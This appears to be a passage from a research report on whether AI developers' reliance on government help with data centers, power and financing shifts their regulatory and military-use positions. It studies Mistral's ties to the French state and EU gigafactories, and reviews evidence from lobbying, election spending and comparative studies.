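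Macron's office called the campus an €8.5 billion investment in 2025, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia, UAE’s MGX plan to build Europe’s largest data center*. A year later, Agence France-Presse described it as a €50 billion project in Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*. The lower figure probably covers only the early stages. At the cost per megawatt given by Cleary Gottlieb, €8.5 billion would build and equip roughly 310 to 460 megawatts, while the full 1.4 gigawatts would cost at least $29 billion.

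In June 2026 the partners raised their target to up to 3 gigawatts across France and said they would soon choose a second site. Macron and a senior Abu Dhabi official attended the announcement. Gulf Today (2026) describes Mistral as a shareholder in Campus AI and its "anchor French AI champion", which will receive computing capacity at each site.

The June announcement doesn't give the partners' percentages, so it isn't clear how much of the campus the French public owns. Two of the four partners are state investors, France's Bpifrance and a fund that belongs to Abu Dhabi. The partners still call the campus "sovereign" infrastructure. Besides investing through Bpifrance, France contributes through RTE, which public bodies control, and through the state-owned power company EDF, another partner in the project.

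Mistral is therefore exposed to the French state as an investor, a power supplier and a customer. The state could slow the campus down, but doing so would hurt the state-owned bank and a project that Macron has promoted in person, and it would offend Abu Dhabi. Mistral also has its own data center, so it doesn't have to wait for Fouju to open.

### The EU's gigafactories

On July 30, 2026, the European Union opened bidding for up to seven AI "gigafactories", large data centers that will sell computing time to companies, researchers and public bodies. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the European Commission is offering €10 billion of public money and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors.

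The public money will mostly buy computing time. EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and its member states jointly buy supercomputers, calls them an "anchor customer" in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Suppose a gigafactory needs €1 billion of revenue a year, and public buyers commit to €300 million. Lenders can count on that money even if start-ups rent less than expected. But if start-ups rent nothing, the public buyers still owe only €300 million, and the owners and lenders bear the €700 million shortfall. Under its guarantee in Ohio, by contrast, Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults.

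Little of the public money is certain. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the firm EU commitment at around €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. The rest depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028, which governments haven't agreed on. Each state has to finance its share of any gigafactory on its own territory, according to EuroHPC JU.

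The €30 billion total also looks tight. Open Future reports that four sites need at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three need at least 100,000 each, a total of at least 600,000. Mistral's loan in March worked out at about €52,000 per chip. At that price, the chips alone would cost about €31 billion, excluding buildings and power lines. Large buyers may get a discount, and some bidders may choose cheaper chips.

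In October the organizers moved the deadline from November 12 to December 3 after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is weak evidence about demand, since bidders for large contracts tend to submit at the last moment. On November 5 the organizers extended the deadline for one of the two lots again, to February 4, 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The other lot kept its December deadline.

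France has signed the joint purchasing agreement but plans to contribute only €100 million, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026) lists five countries backing the largest sites, and France isn't among them. Perhaps France sees less need for such a site because it already has Fouju.

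Other plans could direct public money toward Mistral. At a Paris summit in December 2026, Mistral and ASML agreed to develop European computing capacity together. The Commission is also preparing a fund that could buy shares in AI companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. But at the same time, seven countries and the Commission launched a separate research lab that will combine public computing with private investment (Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026)). If that lab trains its own large models, Mistral may have to share its status as champion.

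### France takes up Mistral's argument

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act mainly covered uses of AI, with strict duties for risky ones such as screening job applicants. In June 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of the underlying models.

Mistral argued that the law should regulate applications rather than models. It compared a model to a programming language, which can be used in a harmless product or a dangerous one, and said that heavy paperwork for every model would favor American companies with large legal departments. Supporters of the Parliament's version replied that only the developer can inspect a model's training data or fix a dangerous ability inside it, and that a small business building on the model can't.

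Mistral had unusually good access to the French government. Cédric O, France's digital minister until May 2022, advised the company and owned shares in it. In June 2023, he helped organize an open letter in which more than 150 executives criticized the Parliament's text. That September, the government appointed him and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, to its committee on generative AI.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the AI Act's binding rules for models with "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. This was very close to what Mistral wanted. Thierry Breton, the French commissioner in charge of the law, said Mistral was defending its business rather than the public interest.

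The three governments got only part of what they asked for. The final law requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and to publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Developers that make their models' weights openly available are exempt from some duties, unless the models are among the most powerful. This exemption helped Mistral. Days after the deal, Macron complained that Europe would regulate things it no longer invented.

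In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and a new model whose weights it kept private. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled because France had defended the company as an independent European champion of open models. French officials reportedly hadn't known about the deal during the negotiations.

### A request for delay and a signature

On July 3, 2025, Mensch and the heads of more than 40 other European companies asked the Commission to postpone the AI Act's main remaining duties by two years. They wanted simpler rules and more time to prepare. The Commission refused to delay the rules for general-purpose models, which took effect that August.

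Yet Mistral agreed to sign the EU's code of practice for those models within days of its publication on July 10. The code covers transparency, copyright and, for the most powerful models, safety. Signing is voluntary and gives developers a recognized way to show that they comply with the law. Mistral would have had to obey the law anyway, so signing the code did not contradict its request for a delay. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also signed. Meta's refusal shows that a large developer could stay out, although refusing would have been more awkward for Mistral as Europe's best-known AI company.

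France again moved toward the companies' position. In November 2025 it joined Germany in calling for a 12-month delay to the rules for high-risk uses, and the next day the Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months. But many other companies and governments had asked for the same. The delay also did little to ease Mistral's duties as a model developer, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026 (Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026)).

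### Mistral's answer to calls for a slowdown

When American developers began asking for strict laws in September 2026, Mistral accused some of them of using the moment to strengthen their market position (Boursorama, *Appels à réguler l'IA*, 2026). Two weeks later, Mensch said the American safety debate was a cover for rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, *'A cover for the negligence'*, 2026). In October he warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up on the most advanced AI (Constantin, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, 2026).

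His accusation resembles David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, but Mistral has a commercial interest in making it. A company trying to catch up could lose customers and investors by slowing down. A limit that applied only to the most capable models might help Mistral, though, because the leaders would have to wait while it caught up.

Mistral and nine other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, then signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which Macron hosted on November 9. They promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it is too weak.

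Mistral's signing of the French president's declaration is the most likely case of French influence on its safety position. Mensch had been dismissing the safety debate six weeks earlier. Google and Meta didn't sign, but refusing would have been embarrassing for Mistral as France's national champion. However, the declaration didn't ask Mistral to slow down, so the company could sign without going back on anything it had said in September.

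### Defense work

Mistral seems never to have banned military work. It released its first model in September 2023 under a standard open-source license that lets anyone use the model for any purpose, including military ones. At the time, Meta's license for Llama still banned military use.

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Mistral announced a partnership with Helsing, a German defense company that makes AI software and attack drones. They planned to develop models that take in images and language and choose actions, so that military equipment could interpret its surroundings and communicate with its operators. France and the UAE were promoting the agreement that led to the Fouju campus at the same summit, so it's impossible to tell from the timing whether the campus and the Helsing deal were connected. However, Mistral's permissive license predates both by more than a year.

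The French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral in January 2026. The agreement gives the armed forces and related public bodies, such as the nuclear research agency CEA, access to Mistral's models on French infrastructure. France wants to control the technology its military uses and avoid relying on a foreign supplier. The AI Act doesn't restrict this work, because it exempts systems used only for military purposes.

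No public dispute has arisen over what the French military may do with Mistral's models, so we don't know whether the company would refuse a request. If the ministry runs the models on its own machines, Mistral would have as little technical control over their use as Anthropic had at the Pentagon.

### Who influenced whom

The French government probably moved toward Mistral on regulation more than Mistral moved toward the government. In May 2022, when France chaired the negotiations among EU member states, it circulated a draft that put some duties on general-purpose AI. Eighteen months later, France opposed binding rules for models. By then, Mistral had been founded and its advisers sat on a government committee. The draft is imperfect evidence of France's own view, because the country chairing the negotiations has to look for compromises.

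Mistral was not solely responsible for the change. ChatGPT had shown how far ahead American companies were, and Macron already wanted a strong French technology industry. Germany and Italy took the same position, and Germany had its own AI start-up to protect. Mistral may have mostly given Macron a good example and some technical arguments for a policy he already found attractive.

Bpifrance's shareholding makes the timing less clear, because it dates from June 2023, before France's proposal. Mistral has had a financial tie to the state for nearly its whole existence, so there is no long period without one for comparison. But the much larger commitment to Fouju came in 2025, after Mistral's opposition to rules for models was well established. Its willingness to supply the military is also consistent with its earlier license.

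The US government approves power projects and chip exports, and it can also punish a developer over safety or military use. France has less power over Mistral's regulation, because the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for models. France can lobby for Mistral in Brussels but can't exempt it from the law, as the 2023 negotiations showed.

France would also find Mistral harder to replace than the Pentagon would Anthropic. The Pentagon could switch to OpenAI, Google or xAI, but no other French developer could easily take over Mistral's role. A French threat to withdraw support would therefore be less believable, and Mistral can ask for help knowing that the government needs it to succeed. The risk in France is that officials become reluctant to regulate a company whose failure would embarrass them.

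If Mistral joins a group that wins a gigafactory contract, the European Commission would help buy its computing time while also enforcing the AI Act against it, with fines of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission might be lenient with a project it had paid for. It could also use the contracts to demand more safety, since it wants gigafactories to support AI that meets EU standards on "data protection, safety, security, and ethics", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*.

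## Evidence across many companies

Several studies compare many AI companies, which reduces the risk of reading too much into one company's history. None measures how much each company depends on governments for its data centers, so they provide only indirect evidence. Researchers in medicine and public contracting have better data on the effects of money, but the relationships they study differ from the one between an AI developer and a government.

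### Submissions to the White House

The 2025 White House consultation on an AI action plan drew 10,068 published comments. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of them closely and used a language model to sort the full set into six categories by worldview. These include "accelerationists", who want fast development with few rules, and "safety advocates", who want safeguards against the worst risks.

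They class OpenAI, Meta and Amazon as accelerationists. Microsoft and IBM put more weight on trust and voluntary standards, and Anthropic stood out for arguing for safety. These differences don't line up with how much outside money the companies needed. Meta could easily pay for its data centers in 2024 and OpenAI couldn't, yet they asked for similar things. Large technology companies of every kind also wanted help with energy and infrastructure, so wanting that help doesn't explain why they differed on safety.

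The classification has some weaknesses. Two language models assigned the same worldview to a comment only about 85% of the time. The models' instructions also listed phrases such as "maintain global dominance" as typical of accelerationists, and Trump's order calling for the plan used very similar language. A company that repeated the president's words might look keener on deregulation than it was, although the models were told not to rely on key phrases alone. More importantly, everyone wrote to the same new administration within the same five weeks, so the comments can't show whether anyone's position had changed.

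In *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, Georgetown student Rishi Dinesh compares the companies' requests with the plan the White House published that July. He finds some very specific matches. For example, Meta asked for a nationwide Clean Water Act permit for data centers, and the plan proposed to explore one. But Google, OpenAI and Meta all wanted looser export controls, and the plan called for stricter enforcement.

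Dinesh thinks the matches can't be a coincidence, partly because the law requires agencies to consider public comments. That duty applies to binding regulations, but the action plan was a policy document. He also credits Meta with the plan's support for open models because, he says, no other top company discussed them. But Carvão and colleagues quote a passage from OpenAI's submission in which the company said the country needs both open and closed models. The administration wanted to build quickly anyway, so the companies may have supplied details for a policy it had already chosen.

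A larger study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on whether companies capture regulators by swamping them with technical information. It extracted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that comments alone give industry control over the information regulators see.

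Companies have other ways to reach officials, such as testifying at hearings. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Counts of citations and witnesses also leave out private conversations between companies and officials, such as those about power plants.

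### China as an argument for lighter rules

The law professor Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that companies use rivalry with China to get lighter regulation. He uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that the United States must win the AI race and that safety rules endanger the country by slowing it down. OpenAI, for instance, warned in its submission that China was determined to overtake America by 2030 and that a patchwork of state laws could undermine America's lead.

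Abiri thinks this reasoning depends on three false assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation slows companies down substantially, and that moving faster makes a country safer overall. He disputes the first by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If each country drops its safeguards to stay ahead of the other, both end up less safe.

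He may be right about the policy, but his evidence about companies consists of selected quotations, and he doesn't count how often companies that mention China also ask for lighter rules. Anthropic fits his argument poorly because it cited rivalry with China to argue for stricter export controls and mandatory tests of dangerous models. A company can therefore talk about China without supporting deregulation.

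The argument is also older than the data center deals. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which Abiri cites, included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Facebook was very profitable and didn't need government help with financing. Developers that need such help have a reason to use the argument, but so does almost any large American technology company that wants to avoid regulation.

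### Scores for voluntary commitments

Companies' actions can be more informative than their requests. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, such as testing their models for dangers and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., August 2025) scored each company on how well it had kept them.

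The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two of them answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on about 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average score was 53%.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
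| Amazon and Meta | 67% |
| Apple (the lowest) | 13% |

The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is a single question out of 30. Companies without audio or image models also got the points for watermarking audio and images, worth up to 13 percentage points, without having to do anything. The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, where 11 companies got zero. (The paper gives the average there as both 17% and 22.9%. Only the lower figure is possible, since nobody got more than two of the three points.)

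A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with that score might still have good security that it prefers not to describe. A high score doesn't show why a company kept its promises. OpenAI may have kept its promises because it cared about safety, because customers expected it, or because voluntary measures weaken the case for binding ones. It ranked first the same year it opposed California's SB 1047.

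OpenAI and Anthropic needed outside money most and scored highest, which doesn't fit the simple worry that companies that need such money neglect their promises. But they are also specialist AI companies that publish a lot about their models. Both also got a point that no other company did because they had agreements with the government's AI Safety Institute, so a close relationship with the government counted as keeping a promise.

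The evidence ends three weeks before Stargate was announced at the White House, so it can't show any effect of that deal. Anyone who scores the same companies again could use it as a baseline.

### Lobbying disclosures

American companies have to report what they spend on federal lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic used to spend little, and both have increased their budgets quickly.

| Company | 2020 to part of 2025 | First half of 2026 | AI bills among all bills lobbied on in 2024 |
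|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $58.2 million | about $6.5 million | 22 of 103 |
| Microsoft | $44.2 million | about $5 million | 30 of 126 |
| OpenAI | $2.6 million | $2.22 million | 9 of 9 |
| Anthropic | $1.4 million | $3.53 million | 4 of 4 |

The 2026 figures come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times, and the other figures come from Dinesh. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

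Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending in the first half of 2026, while it was also in a dispute with the Pentagon. It spent about 60% more than OpenAI, which has the larger government-backed projects. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* links a further jump in the third quarter to the prospect of more regulation, which affects every developer regardless of how it pays for its data centers.

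These figures are very weak evidence of companies' positions. A lobbying report lists the bills and agencies involved, but it doesn't have to include which side the company took or how it divided the money between, say, power lines and safety rules. Dinesh found AI bills by searching their titles for words like "algorithms", so his count would miss an energy bill that mattered a lot to a data center. An executive who spends less than a fifth of their time lobbying for the company doesn't have to register as a lobbyist, so a chief executive's conversations with a cabinet secretary may not appear in the register.

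### Election spending

The industry put far more into the 2026 midterms than into lobbying. AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

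Leading the Future, one of two rival networks, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, and NOTUS lists OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI search company Perplexity among its main donors that year. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws without adequate federal protections. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit $40 million and Amodei gave $1 million.

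Anthropic stipulated that its money couldn't go toward elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). This limits less than it sounds, because if Anthropic covers a group's research and advocacy, the group can spend other donors' money on campaigns.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional races. The biggest contest was a June Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

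After that, Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) finds that most of the AI and cryptocurrency money in competitive races went to losing candidates. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

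The advertisements don't reveal much about policy. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that said approvingly that a Utah Democrat had "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". The donors apparently cared more about having allies in both parties than about which party won.

Anthropic's $40 million supported a position the Trump administration disliked, during a year when the administration had punished the company. The amount was only about five hours of its third-quarter revenue, so the main risk was annoying officials further. Brockman's donations make OpenAI's views harder to judge. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules in September and welcomed state laws in the meantime, while Brockman, its president, was a major donor to a group that wants light rules and no state laws.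 A study of company statements alone would miss these donations.

### Drug trials and public contracts

Medical researchers have measured the effect of sponsorship much more precisely. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a systematic review of 75 papers, compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that a treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 studies with other funding reached a favorable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

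The usual measures of study quality didn't explain the difference. Sponsors can get favorable results without anyone lying, for example by testing a drug against a weak alternative. The conclusions of sponsored studies were also less likely to agree with their results. This is relevant to AI developers because a policy position is also a judgment about what the evidence means, and money could affect that judgment without anyone giving an order.

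But we can't use the size of this effect to estimate the effect in AI. A drug company that sponsors a study of its own product profits directly from a good result, while a government that helps with a power plant may not care what the data center's tenant thinks about safety testing. Drug companies may also fund trials they already expect to succeed, just as governments may choose developers that already agree with them.

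Research on contractors' political donations is closer to the subject because it involves governments. *The Spoils of Victory* (Taylor Boas, F. Daniel Hidalgo and Neal Richardson, 2014) compares companies that donated to narrow winners in elections for Brazil's Congress with companies that donated to narrow losers, since luck largely separates the two groups. When a ruling-party candidate won, public works companies that had donated to the candidate received extra contracts worth at least 14 times their donations.

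Audinga Baltrunaite (2020) studied the same relationship in Lithuania, using a ban on corporate donations. After the ban, former donors' chance of winning a public contract fell by about five percentage points compared with companies that hadn't donated.

Both studies suggest that officials who have discretion over contracts reward their supporters. An AI developer that believed this would have a reason to please an administration before the administration allocated land or power. But the studies measure what companies got for their money, not whether government business changed what companies said. American law also bars federal contractors from donating to federal candidates and super PACs, although their executives can give personally. A large AI developer is also harder to replace than a road builder, so it might not have to be as accommodating.

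### A study that could isolate the effect

No published study appears to isolate the effect of infrastructure financing on AI developers' positions. Researchers could use mostly public records to test quantitatively whether developers' positions changed after a tie began, and whether developers without the tie changed theirs too. These are the first two of the four questions used to judge the cases.

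The researchers would first collect every position with a known date that they could find, including testimony, letters on bills, usage rules and contract terms. They would remove names and dates, then have several people score each position, perhaps from 0 for opposing all binding safety rules to 10 for supporting strict ones. They would score military use on a separate scale. They would also record silence on major bills, because a nervous company may stop commenting.

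Next, researchers would measure each developer's exposure every month. They could reasonably define it as the share of the developer's planned computing capacity that still needs a particular government's approval or support. If a developer plans 10 gigawatts and 4 await federal decisions, its exposure is 40%. If officials irrevocably approve 3 of those 4, its exposure falls to 10%, even though it has just received a lot of help. Counting pending applications also captures developers that have not yet received any support.

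Suppose an exposed developer's score falls from 7 to 4 in the year after talks begin, while less exposed developers' scores fall from 6 to 5. The estimated effect of the talks is the difference between the two drops, which is 2 points. This assumes that all the scores would have changed by the same amount without the talks, which the researchers could partly check by looking at earlier years.

The biggest problem is that there are so few developers. If two out of six were heavily exposed, they would be one of 15 possible pairs, so the probability that they would shift more than all the others by chance would be one in 15, or 6.7%. That is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With four exposed companies out of twelve, the probability would be about 0.2%. So the study would probably have to include cloud companies, chipmakers and smaller developers, or follow the same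 companies through several deals with different governments.

A change of government would be the best test of whether exposure matters. If it does, the most exposed developers should move toward a new president's views more than the others do, whatever those views are. A developer that sincerely dislikes regulation would keep saying so to a president who wants more of it. The next president takes office in January 2029, when most of the Ohio campus will probably not yet have power.

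A smaller test may already be possible. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google reportedly wanted the Ohio power that OpenAI secured in August 2026. If the hope of getting it had kept them quiet, they should have become more outspoken after they lost, at least compared with companies that never asked for it. OpenAI's security breach in July and the calls for a slowdown in September would make such a change hard to detect in positions on safety, so researchers might do better to look at the companies' statements on energy or trade.

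Any version of the study would also need dates for the start of talks, which permit applications and lobbying reports would give only roughly.
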